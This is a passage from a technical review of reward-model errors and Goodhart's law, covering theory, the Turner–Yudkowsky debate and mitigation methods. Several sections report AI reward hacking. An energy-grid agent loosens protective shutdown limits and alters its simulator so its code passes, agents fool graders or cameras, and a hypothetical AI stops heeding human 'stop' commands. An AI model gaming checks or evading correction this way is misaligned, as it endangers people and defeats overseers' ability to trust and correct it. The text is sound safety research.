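The researchers could not learn much about one-in-a-million responses from samples of this size, so they also searched for sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the base policy by 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. This suggests that a KL penalty would discourage such sequences, but a better search might find higher scores. The test also measured the scores rather than their errors and covered only two models.

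### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate the independence assumption, and they give an example of what can happen when it fails. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Estimates are exact for actions worth less than −1 or more than 1, and have normal noise with a variance of 4 for the rest. Every estimate is unbiased, and none of the errors are heavy-tailed.

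The highest estimates nevertheless come mostly from mediocre actions, because a mediocre action with a lucky error is much more common than a truly outstanding one. As the agent selects harder, the expected true value levels off at 1 instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the noisy actions, those worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high estimate.)

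El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. At every level of true value, the errors average zero and have the same variance, but their tails are heavier for worse actions. The true value of the chosen action then falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

When errors depend on the true value, lighter error tails can be more harmful. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, true values are positive and average 1, and the errors tend to be largest when the true value is near zero. If b sets how quickly the error tail shrinks and η is the smallest possible error, the expected true value above a high threshold m is about (η/m)^(b−1). When m is ten times η, this is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for the lighter tail with b = 5.

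Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong selection, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may have features people dislike. They also acknowledge that the reward models in Gao's experiments may have had heavier tails.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance when optimisation will become harmful, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The two normal examples support the first claim, because they had identical estimates but opposite results. But someone who can check true outcomes can increase optimisation pressure gradually and look for a decline, as Huang and colleagues did with maths problems. This is much harder when checking takes a lot of time or money, and dangerous when a single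 failure would be irreversible. Maier and colleagues also argue that the strong form of the law is plausibly the default, but the theorems establish it only for particular kinds of error.

### How much information does a safe reward need?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent with no estimation error. A designer specifies the reward once. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.

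Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there harmlessly. The second is the value of expertly maximising an arbitrary reward, which could lead a superintelligent robot to rearrange the world beyond recognition. They assume that the second baseline is much worse than the first.

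Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's true preferences that the reward must contain to keep expected performance above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(T‖B)

T is the threshold, and B is the value of maximising an arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes whose chances of "yes" are T and B. p is a capable agent's average chance of success for the most attainable outcome, meaning the one it can bring about in the most environments.

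D is large when safe outcomes are rare. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in 1,000, the reward has to identify safe outcomes for about 1,000 different situations.

For example, if T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about someone's preferences, but a dataset of that size is feasible.

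Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent that runs an energy grid. They treat an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, so they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own calculation, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each record is. If one record in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough, and terabytes are necessary only if safe records are unimaginably rare.

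The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the values of the others. But if a record of the grid running smoothly is good, the same record with one sensor reading changed is probably good too. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

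That argument is weaker for the broad groups people care about. "The lights stay on and nobody is hurt" covers a huge number of records, and a capable agent could probably achieve one of them in almost any environment. If p is close to 1, the minimum in the example drops from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3. Specifying a safe reward might still be difficult, but the theorem would no longer prove that it is.

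Another assumption is that attainable outcomes are independent of the designer's preferences. This is questionable because people choose their surroundings and shape them to suit their preferences.

The harm also depends on the reward staying fixed. In the energy grid example, the reward depends on the number of outages and simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code passes, which creates a serious risk of a blackout. An engineer who notices this could correct the reward, but Marklund and colleagues stress that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They suggest that agents could keep learning what people want as they act. They also note that developers usually stop updating a system before deploying it, and such a system may not be explicitly maximising a reward.

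Marklund and colleagues' final result, "Goldilocks' Law", is that limiting the agent's capabilities can make a poor reward useful. The agent starts from a set of policies that require no knowledge of the environment, then favours those with higher expected rewards. Each policy's probability is proportional to exp(λ × expected reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that for any positive limit on information, however small, there are a reward within that limit and a value of λ that let the agent do better than it would with no information. The only other condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others.

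The delivery robot illustrates the idea. Suppose it starts with an equal chance of taking each of the three routes:

| Pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 |
| 1 | 6.99 |
| 100 | 5.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 |

Weak optimisation rules out the long route, which correctly gets a low reward, but strong optimisation also exploits the 0.01 difference in reward between the flower beds and the pavement.

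A designer cannot use the theorem to find a suitable reward or value of λ, and the improvement may be tiny. When λ is close to zero, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between expected reward and true value across the starting policies. With three routes, that covariance is positive, so a little pressure helps. If the robot could choose only between the pavement and the flower beds, the covariance would be negative and any amount of pressure would do harm.

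## Should an agent maximise its own evaluation of actions at all?

With most remedies for a critic's errors, the agent still searches for an action with a high estimate, and developers try to make the estimate more accurate or the search less extreme. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that searching in this way is itself the mistake. They are concerned with very capable AI systems that make long plans in the real world.

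### The case against searching for high evaluations

Turner and Baker describe a system with two parts. An actor proposes plans, and a grader scores them. The grader could be a learned critic, a formula or a simulated person. In their main example, developers want an AI to make diamonds. The argument runs as follows:

1. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest score, and it searches a huge range of plans.
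2. Some of those plans would fool the grader into giving a higher score than any plan that really produces diamonds.
3. Nobody will build a grader that a capable actor cannot fool.
4. The actor will therefore choose a plan that fools the grader, so developers should not build agents this way.

Developers can change what the actor aims at and how broadly it searches. It is an empirical question whether plans that fool the grader exist, and whether anyone can build a grader that resists them. The recommendation also assumes that some other design would work better, which is partly an empirical question.

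Even rare errors matter because the number of possible plans is so large. If an agent has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Suppose the grader mistakenly rates one in a trillion of them highly. An agent that considers five plans at random has a 5-in-a-trillion chance of finding one of these, but an agent that searches every plan will find 100 million of them.

Turner personally estimates a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. Turner acknowledges trivial exceptions, such as a grader that gives a score of 1 to one exact sequence of movements and 0 to everything else, and limits the claim to plans that the designers could not have written down themselves.

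Turner and Baker illustrate the problem with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. In one version, the child cares only about choosing plans that the mother would rate highly. This child works hard at first, but later notices that plans involving the gym teacher get slightly better ratings because the mother has a crush on the teacher. Eventually the child discovers that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard, with head tilted at a certain angle, would raise the mother's predicted rating from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million. In the other version, the child cares about working hard and has no reason to look for such symbols.

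The symbols exploit a fixed flaw in the mother's judgement, so averaging many of her ratings would not help. The child can find such symbols by searching an accurate mental model of her for inputs that produce high ratings, without physically interfering with her.

### Letting values guide the search

Turner's alternative is an agent like the second child, whose values influence which plans it thinks of. Turner uses "value" for anything that sways decisions in certain situations. Someone who values sweets may have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for them when hungry, and would still value sweets after losing one of these habits. On this account, a value can be imperfect without causing disaster, because no part of the agent searches for the situation that triggers it most strongly.

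In Turner's example, the second child's friends are talking about a video game before a maths lesson. The child predicts that staying with them will lead to daydreaming in class and learning less. Because the child wants to work hard, they look for a way out, ask a friend about a homework problem and start to walk away. The child has compared plans by their likely effect on learning, without asking which would earn the highest rating for diligence.

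An agent can also evaluate its methods of planning. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay points out that an exhaustive searcher considers the consequences of carrying out each plan, but not the consequences of using a particular method to find plans. Suppose that considering five ordinary ideas would yield a plan worth 8 that the agent's evaluator rates at 9, while an exhaustive search would yield a worthless plan rated at 10 million. If the agent compares the two plans by their ratings, it picks the worthless one. But if it compares the two methods, knowing that its evaluator can badly overrate plans, it expects 8 from the ordinary ideas and nothing from the search, so it doesn't start the search.

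This second agent still picks the option with the higher expected value. But it chooses between two methods rather than among 10²⁰ plans, so there are far fewer chances for an extreme error. It does need to know roughly how its evaluator fails.

Turner's later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". It argues that robust grading is unnecessary because it is easy to describe plausible ways of training an agent without it. One proposal is to reward a pretrained model whenever it collects a diamond, in the hope that it comes to value diamonds. A plausible description is much weaker evidence than a trained agent would be.

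### Yudkowsky's case that the errors remain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination described earlier, agrees that strong optimisation finds the errors in an imperfect measure. But *Goodhart's Curse* applies this argument to any goal an AI might be given, however the AI represents it. As with the delivery robot, learning more does not correct a misspecified target, and he expects a more capable AI to find more of the target's errors.

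One solution is to have the AI treat its goal as an uncertain estimate of what people want. Yudkowsky replies that people must also define what treating it this way means, and the AI's search will exploit any mistake in that definition.

Suppose developers define human values by some property of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as useful evidence about those values. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, under this definition, people most want heroin. It is now certain about its target, so it learns nothing more from the shouting. If the developers instead choose a target that the AI can never learn much about, the shouting may never influence it. If they make the AI extremely cautious about its uncertainty, it may never act.

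Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has worked out exactly when the curse applies. One clue is that maximising a goal can increase a measure of it even when maximising the measure would not achieve the goal. An AI that maximised human happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, but one that maximised smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiling faces and produce no happiness.

Turner objects that the argument would also apply to people, who care about their siblings imperfectly. Yet Turner does not expect that becoming far more intelligent would lead to a future that Turner's brother deeply regretted. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that any imperfection leads to disaster, but it rests on introspection about a situation nobody has experienced, and siblings share a biology and an upbringing that an AI would lack.

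### Does every capable planner face the same problem?

In the comments on Turner and Baker's essay, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raises the concern that if one developer's AI looks for the best plan and another's does not, the second will lose to the first. Turner replies that exhaustive search is inefficient because the agent has to spend effort defending its evaluator against its own search. Turner says it is better to rule out large parts of the search at the start.

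Dai then asks whether such an agent would still be maximising over the remaining plans. People already avoid considering most possible plans, yet they still join cults and fall for scams. Turner answers that in most of these cases, someone else designed the ideas to be persuasive. Dai counters that many strange ideologies began with people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner accepts this as evidence that dangerous ideas are more common than Turner had thought.

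Dai adds that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to do as much thinking as that society does. Suppose one idea in a billion is dangerously persuasive. Someone who considers a million ideas has about a 0.1% chance of coming across one, but a million such people will come across about a thousand between them. Considering only a few plans at a time therefore offers limited protection to an agent that makes an enormous number of decisions.

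They also disagree about charitable funders, who evaluate many proposals from applicants trying to impress them. Dai notes that nobody considers the funders' task hopeless, and that funders try to make their evaluations harder to exploit. Turner agrees that they should, since such applicants exist, but says that someone designing a system from scratch should not include a component that aims to impress the funders.

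Other commenters discuss whether generating plausible plans is really a form of maximisation. One compares asking a language model for an essay with searching for the single text that it rates highest. The search may well return the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. If that text has a probability of one in a million, and a trillion sensible essays have a probability of about one in a trillion each, the repetitive text is the most probable one, but sampling would produce it only about once in a million attempts. Sampling and searching can therefore behave very differently even with the same model.

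How an agent gets its values is a harder problem for Turner. When Dai asks how the mother would make her child care about hard work, Turner suggests well-timed praise and sweets, and argues that it must be possible because some people care about hard work. But rewards can instil the wrong values. A child praised for taking difficult courses may come to value difficulty and choose ever harder courses while getting worse grades. An AI that earns a reward by holding a picture of diamonds in front of a camera might come to value pictures. It would then pursue pictures without having to fool an internal evaluator.

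An agent that maximises evaluations works as intended only if it aims for high scores from the intended evaluator and that evaluator has no errors the agent can exploit. An agent like the second child only needs to acquire the right values. This seems to favour Turner's design, but developers probably cannot instil the right values unless they judge the agent's behaviour accurately during training. If their judgement is poor, either design can fail.

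During training, however, they judge only what the agent actually does, whereas an evaluator exposed to exhaustive search has to be right about every possible plan. Turner's design therefore makes the task easier if the values generalise well from training and survive as the agent becomes more capable, and whether they do is an empirical question.

It is also unclear which agents Turner's argument rules out. Turner has sketched an agent in code that samples five changes to its current plan, predicts how many diamonds each would produce, adopts one that raises the number, and repeats. This looks much like maximising an estimate. After 1,000 rounds, the agent may have evaluated 5,000 changes, and the small improvements in its estimate can include small errors that add up.

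Turner answers that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans. An agent trained to make diamonds would mostly think of ways to make diamonds, while an agent trained to get high scores would also think of ways to fool the scorer. Turner has admitted being unsure exactly how to distinguish the two kinds of agent. Researchers could test part of this answer by training agents in both ways and comparing the plans they propose.

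### Three ways of using a critic

The disagreement is easier to assess for particular uses of a critic:

| Use of the critic | Turner's view | What Yudkowsky's argument implies |
|---|---|---|
| Only to train a policy | Can work, because the policy need not aim for high estimates | Training can still amplify the critic's overestimates |
| To compare a few plans at each decision | Errors are usually modest if the agent is not trying to fool the critic | Errors grow as the agent considers more plans |
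| To search every possible plan | Fails in any rich environment | Fails unless the critic has no serious overestimates |

Turner writes that his "critique is not of actor/critic training processes". A policy that has learned from a critic may never represent the critic or try to score highly with it. Developers can remove the critic after training, and the policy will not search for new errors in it.

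But the policy can keep bad habits it has already learned. If it learned to write long answers because a reward model overrated them, it will keep writing them after the reward model is gone. Yudkowsky notes that following a gradient is an implicit search that amplifies upward errors, even though it never compares a list of options. Kim and colleagues' robot model, MolmoAct2, became less successful after this kind of training.

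FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) likewise predicts that a system is more likely to exploit a second model that supplies its training signal. Exploitation is less likely if the system's goal is largely independent of the second model's output, for example when developers use that model only to inspect the system. A commenter on Turner and Baker's essay suggests that learning from experience is also an unlimited search for errors, but may be slow enough to be safe.

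Turner expects the optimizer's curse to be mild when an agent compares a few plans at each decision. A person who considers five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not, in Turner's sense, trying to maximise an evaluation. But MolmoAct2 collapsed with only four candidates, so having few options is not enough to keep an agent safe. This result doesn't refute Turner's argument, because the argument concerns agents that can reflect on their own planning, and MolmoAct2 did not do this.

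Turner and Yudkowsky largely agree about exhaustive search, but they differ on whether a highly capable agent would resemble an exhaustive searcher closely enough to fail in the same way. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, argues that some existing systems avoid the problem because they only predict. The commenter's example is Gato, which DeepMind trained to imitate recorded behaviour in many tasks, and which has no planner or reward function to search against. But the commenter cannot think of a reinforcement learning design that could scale to very high capability without searching for inputs that fool its value function, and expects a pure imitator to struggle to handle new tasks or exceed human ability.

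Even a strong search can be harmless when the range of possible actions is small enough. In the Atari game Breakout, an agent that maximises its score learns to play well, because it can't get a very high score by playing badly.

### Are there true values for the estimate to miss?

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, uses curve fitting as a toy model of learning human values. People rate some actions, a program fits a curve to the ratings, and the AI chooses the action with the highest predicted rating.

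For example, suppose each action has a number from 0 to 6, and people who thought carefully would rate action x at 10 − x. The program has ratings for only five of the actions, and each is half a point too high or too low. It fits a fourth-degree polynomial, which is flexible enough to pass through all five:

| Action | Careful rating | Collected rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
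| 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5 | none | 20.5 |
| 6 | 4 | none | 68.5 |

The AI chooses action 6, the worst. If it could choose only among the actions people had rated, it would pick action 0, the best. It would also choose action 0 if it used a straight line fitted to the same ratings, which predicts a rating of 10.1 for that action. Steiner suggests favouring simpler curves for this reason, though the highest prediction will still tend to be slightly too high.

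Steiner thinks the model leaves out an important difficulty. The model starts with points on a curve, but in reality someone has to interpret a complicated situation before it can be rated, and the choice of interpretation affects what counts as an error.

Suppose an AI covers a camera with an attractive picture, and the person watching the screen gives it exactly the high rating that the AI predicted. The AI's estimate of the rating has no error, but we call the result a failure because we think the person wanted the room itself to look nice. This assumes that the person has beliefs and desires and was mistaken about what the camera showed. If we model the person only as a physical system that presses a "like" button, the AI has succeeded.

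Steiner prefers the first kind of model but argues that no single model of a person is the true one. People also have preferences about how others should interpret them, and those preferences can be vague or contradictory. Steiner therefore tries to explain these failures without assuming a complete set of true values.

Some outcomes are failures on any sensible account of what the programmers wanted. When OpenAI trained an AI to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, it learned to drive in a circle and collect the same bonuses repeatedly. The boat kept crashing, caught fire and never finished the race. Other cases are less clear, because similar people disagree, or because one person would reach different conclusions after reading the same books in a different order.

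Measuring regret requires a true value for each action, but reasonable accounts of a person's values can disagree about what that value is. Suppose one account puts action A at 10 and action B at 6, while another puts them at 4 and 9. Choosing A then has a regret of 0 on the first account and 5 on the second, and more data about what the actions do will not settle which account is right. If a third action, C, is worth 2 on both accounts, choosing it is a mistake either way.

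## Which ways of choosing limit the harm, and at what cost?

Double Q-learning and shrinkage mainly correct the predicted value of the chosen action, while wider gaps between action values or sparser critic training change the estimates before the agent chooses. Other methods change which action the agent chooses, by lowering unreliable estimates, keeping the agent close to a base policy or passing over the action with the highest estimate. A method that guards against one kind of error usually gives up some value when that error is absent.

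### Pessimism with two critics

The simplest form of pessimism trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. A more adjustable form subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average:

score = (Q̂₁ + Q̂₂)/2 − λ|Q̂₁ − Q̂₂|

If the estimates are 8 and 12, their average is 10 and their disagreement is 4. With λ = ½ the score is 8, and this setting always gives the lower estimate. With λ = 1 the score is 6.

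Pessimism helps most when the noise is uneven. In the earlier example with fifty sound actions and fifty bad ones, an agent with one critic chose a bad action 64% of the time. If the agent adds a second critic with independent noise of the same size and uses the lower estimate, the rate falls to about 2%, because both critics must overestimate the same bad action for the agent to choose it.

When every action is equally noisy, taking the lower of two estimates reduces all the actions' values by the same amount on average, so this reduction doesn't improve their order. Averaging the two estimates ranks the actions better, because it leaves noise with 0.71 times the standard deviation of a single estimate, compared with 0.83 times for taking the lower.

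To see why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, split each critic's error into a shared part e and a separate part n:

Q̂₁ = Q + e + n₁ and Q̂₂ = Q + e + n₂

The difference between the estimates is n₁ − n₂, which does not contain e, however large e is. In the example with fifty bad actions, the benefit of the second critic depends heavily on how strongly the two errors are correlated:

| Correlation between the critics' errors | Chance of choosing a bad action |
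|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 64% |

Real critics can share errors for many reasons. They usually learn from the same data, and similar networks tend to give similar value estimates for actions missing from that data.

Pessimism can also stop an agent from learning about good actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 and both critics estimate this correctly. Another is worth 12, but the agent has rarely tried it, and the critics' estimates are 9 and 15. A pessimistic agent uses the lower estimate, 9, so it takes the familiar action, gets 2 less than it could have, and collects no data that would correct the mistake.

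Özalp argues against penalising uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, because an agent should explore actions it has little data on. Özalp's method trains one critic to predict the mean and standard deviation of its next training target, then subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The standard deviation is meant to capture randomness in the rewards, in the moves between states and in the changing policy. This takes less computation than training several critics, but it makes the agent avoid risk. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability. Its mean and standard deviation are both 10, so subtracting 0.2 standard deviations gives 8. The agent would then prefer a certain reward of 9 and get 1 less on average. The argument for exploring is also much weaker when the agent has only a fixed dataset, because it cannot try new actions.

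*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a walking robot's policy after deployment, when the ground is slippery or a leg is carrying extra weight. The robot receives no rewards during this adjustment, so the method updates the policy to raise the estimates of a fixed critic. This alone recovered part of the lost performance but could become unstable when conditions changed a lot. To keep the policy away from narrow, overconfident peaks in the critic's estimates, the method adds a bonus for a kind of uncertainty, favouring actions where the critic predicts a wide spread of returns. The full method gave larger gains, but it also changes which observations the robot learns from, so the bonus may not account for all of the improvement.

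### CARE-VI: pessimism in the training target

CARE-VI, the algorithm behind two of the simulations described earlier, applies pessimism to the critics' training targets. At each update it generates several candidate actions for the next state and looks for one better than the action the ordinary target would use.

It starts by ranking the candidates with the score defined above. The noise may have decided which candidate came first, so CARE-VI keeps a group of leaders. It goes down the ranking until the gap between the top score and the first excluded score exceeds

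√2 · z · u, where z = √(2 ln(2M/δ)) and u = √((d₁² + d²)/4 + 2f²)

M is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted chance of failure. d₁ is the critics' disagreement about the top candidate, and d is their largest disagreement about any candidate from the top one down to the first excluded one. The constant f keeps the threshold from falling to zero when the critics happen to agree. If no gap is large enough, CARE-VI keeps a preset maximum number of candidates.

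Suppose there are 64 candidates, δ is 5%, f is 0.05 and the critics disagree by 0.1 about each leader. Then u is 0.1 and the gap has to exceed 0.56. If the top scores are 10.0, 9.9, 9.7 and 9.3, the fourth is the first to trail the top score by more than 0.56, so CARE-VI keeps the top three.

A third critic then estimates the value of each candidate. CARE-VI puts these estimates and the earlier scores on a common scale, takes a weighted average for each candidate and picks the highest. Suppose the third critic's estimates are 9.2, 9.8 and 9.6, both sets are already on the same scale, and the weights are equal. The averages are 9.60, 9.85 and 9.65, so CARE-VI picks the second candidate. It values that candidate at the third critic's estimate, capped at the average of the first two critics' estimates. If the cap is 10.0, the value stays at 9.8.

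The last part limits how much of the apparent gain enters the target. If the ordinary target would have used a value of 9.4, the gain is 0.4, and a weight of 0.25 would raise the target value to 9.5. The weight falls when the first two critics give different estimates, or when the third critic's estimate for the winner differs from theirs. It also rises from zero to a peak halfway through a set period of training, then returns to zero, after which the ordinary algorithm takes over.

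Zou and colleagues prove a limit on how far the capped value can exceed the true one. The limit includes each critic's systematic bias, so it stays large if all the critics are biased. All three could easily be biased, because they train on the same stored experience and the same targets. An overestimate in a target reaches every critic, including the reviewer.

They tested CARE-VI on four simulated robots, adding it to SAC, TD3 and TD7, a later version of TD3. Each combination had three runs of three million steps. They compared it with the plain algorithms and with two other methods that improve the target by considering alternative actions. CARE-VI had the highest average return in all twelve combinations, by these margins over the next best method:

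| Base algorithm | Hopper | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7.0% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| TD3 | 1.9% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| TD7 | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 14.6% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. On Ant with TD7, for example, CARE-VI averaged 8,512 with a standard deviation of 174, and the next best method averaged 8,487 with a standard deviation of 215. Within one standard deviation of the mean, CARE-VI's range overlaps with the next best method's in every combination except TD3 on Ant. There are six combinations where it doesn't overlap with the plain algorithm's range.

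CARE-VI's twelve wins together are better evidence than any one of them. If all four methods were equally good, a particular method would have about a one in 17 million chance of winning twelve independent comparisons. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but CARE-VI's settings could still have suited these tasks better than the other methods' settings did.

Zou and colleagues also replaced each part with a simpler version. Replacing the adaptive group of leaders lowered returns by 4.4% on average, replacing the third critic's review by 4.3%, and replacing the evidence-based weight by 4.8%. With TD7 the drops were only 1.4%, 1.8% and 0.6%, which are hard to distinguish from chance with only three runs.

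CARE-VI takes more computation because three critics must evaluate every candidate for each target. It still reached 95% of the plain algorithm's score sooner in seven of the twelve combinations.

### Staying close to a base policy

Developers can also discourage an agent from moving far from a base policy, and the type of penalty matters a great deal when a few actions are badly overrated. As described earlier, a KL penalty makes each action's probability proportional to its base probability times exp(score/β). A chi-squared penalty instead uses the divergence

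½ E[(π(a)/π_base(a) − 1)²], with a drawn from the base policy

and multiplies each base probability by

max(0, (score − c)/β)

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially.

Suppose that, of every 1,000 responses from a language model, 900 are useless, 99 are good and one is useless but badly overrated. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10. The table shows what happens when each penalty, and best-of-N, has the setting that gives the most good responses, with a much larger N for comparison:

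| Method | Setting | Good response | Overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| KL penalty | β = 2.2 | 13.6% | 8.2% |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.109 | 90.8% | 9.2% |
| Best-of-N | N = 44 | 94.7% | 4.3% |
| Best-of-N | N = 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The KL penalty does badly because a β small enough to raise the probability of good responses relative to useless ones raises that of the overrated response far more. This is a small-scale version of its failure under heavy tails. Best-of-N does best, but only if someone knows which N to use.

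Huang and colleagues designed a sampling algorithm that applies the chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. It draws N responses to estimate c, then considers responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. In the example with β = 0.109, it accepts every overrated response, a tenth of the good ones on average and none of the useless ones. Good responses are 99 times as common as overrated ones, so about 91% of accepted responses are good.

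The method needs about 92 draws on average to accept a response. If it accepts none within N draws, it returns one more random response. A larger N therefore makes it more likely to accept a response within the limit, but doesn't make it favour high scores more strongly, because only β controls that.

With C measuring coverage and ε the reward model's root-mean-square error, as before, its regret is at most about

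√(C·ε²) + βC + ε²/β

once N is large enough. The best β is ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, they add up to about 0.09, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N at its best N, ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases. Apart from a constant factor, this matches the lowest regret any selection method can guarantee. Sampling in the same way under a KL penalty could take at least exp(R/β) draws, where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, while the chi-squared version needs a small multiple of 10.

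If actual performance starts out better than this guarantee, raising N further can lower it, but never below the guarantee. Choosing the best β also requires knowing C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

On GSM8K, the new algorithm raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 0.9% with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 had lowered it by 5.6%. This gain was about as large as its uncertainty. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N was better by 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. The comparison favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but gave best-of-N a fixed, very large N. In these tests, the new algorithm mainly helped by avoiding harm from a poor reward model.

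Some robot methods take small steps along the critic's gradient, which also keeps the chosen action near the base policy. All these methods limit the harm from the critic's errors, but they also limit how much an accurate critic can improve the choice.

### Discarding unusually high estimates

Park (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies*, uses a much simpler rule for robots. The robot's base policy proposes several short movements and a critic estimates their values. The rule discards any estimate above

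upper quartile + 0.5 × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

and takes the highest one left. Park calls this fence selection, after a standard test for outliers.

Suppose the eight estimates are 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 20. The quartiles are 5, the median of the lower four, and 10, the median of the upper four. The fence is 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5, so the rule discards 20 and takes 11.

This is sensible if 20 is an error. But if the estimates are all correct, perhaps because seven of the movements miss a cup and only one grasps it, the rule discards the best action and loses 9. The rule would also do badly in the example with 1,000 responses, because most groups of 16 would contain so few good responses that both quartiles would be 0. The fence would then be 0 too, and the rule would discard the good responses along with the overrated one.

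The rule fails in the opposite way when too many estimates are wrong. If the eight estimates are 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 20, 21 and 22 and the last three are errors, the upper quartile is 20.5 and the fence is 28.25, so the rule discards nothing and takes 22.

Park tested the rule on 360 simulated kitchen scenes with two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The critic chose among 16 proposals, and in the last column half of them came from each model:

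| Choice | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no critic | 49.7% | 71.1% | not applicable |
| Highest estimate | 51.9% | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| Fence selection | 59.2% | 73.9% | 75.8% |

Fence selection also beat taking the highest estimate with three versions of another critic, trained by TD learning. But with the weakest version, fence selection still lowered π0.5's success from 49.7% to 36.9%, while taking the highest estimate lowered it to 23.1%.

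With proposals from both models, success still fell as the number of candidates grew, from 75.8% at 16 to 67.2% at 64, which is worse than using GR00T N1.5 alone. Each critic comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could change with another run.

In about 3,900 decisions that Park recorded with π0.5, the robot executed the highest-rated proposal only 19% of the time, and usually the second, third or fourth. The rule would do about the same with no unusual errors at all, because the highest of 16 independent, normally distributed values lies above the fence roughly 80% of the time. The rule may therefore help mainly by choosing a slightly lower-rated proposal in most decisions, and less by catching rare errors. Comparing it with always taking the third-highest estimate would be a simple test.

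Gentler selection lowers the average value of the chosen action when the critic's errors have the same spread for every action. If true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the action with the highest of 16 estimates is worth 1.25 on average, and the one with the second-highest is worth 0.91. The fence itself adds almost no computation, but the robot still has to generate 16 proposals and run a large critic on all of them at every decision.

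### Becoming greedy gradually

An agent's estimates are noisiest early in training, so Fox and colleagues make its training targets greedier over time. Their method, G-learning, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with

(1/b) ln Σ ρ(a′) exp(b·Q̂(s′,a′))

where ρ is a simple starting policy, such as choosing at random, and b sets how greedy the target is. When b is close to zero, this is the average estimate under ρ. As b grows, it approaches the maximum.

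In the earlier example with two actions worth 10 and estimates of either 9 or 11, the maximum averages 10.5. The soft version averages 10.22 with b = 1 and approaches 10 as b approaches zero. But if the second action is worth only 6, with the same noise, the maximum averages the correct value of 10, because the noise is too small to change the order. The soft version with b = 1 is then too low, averaging about 9.35, and the plain average is lower still, at 8.

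The best b therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise, which varies between states and during training. Fox and colleagues show that for any update, some b removes the bias, but finding it would require knowing the true values. They instead use b = kt, where t is the number of updates so far, and choose k from five trial runs.

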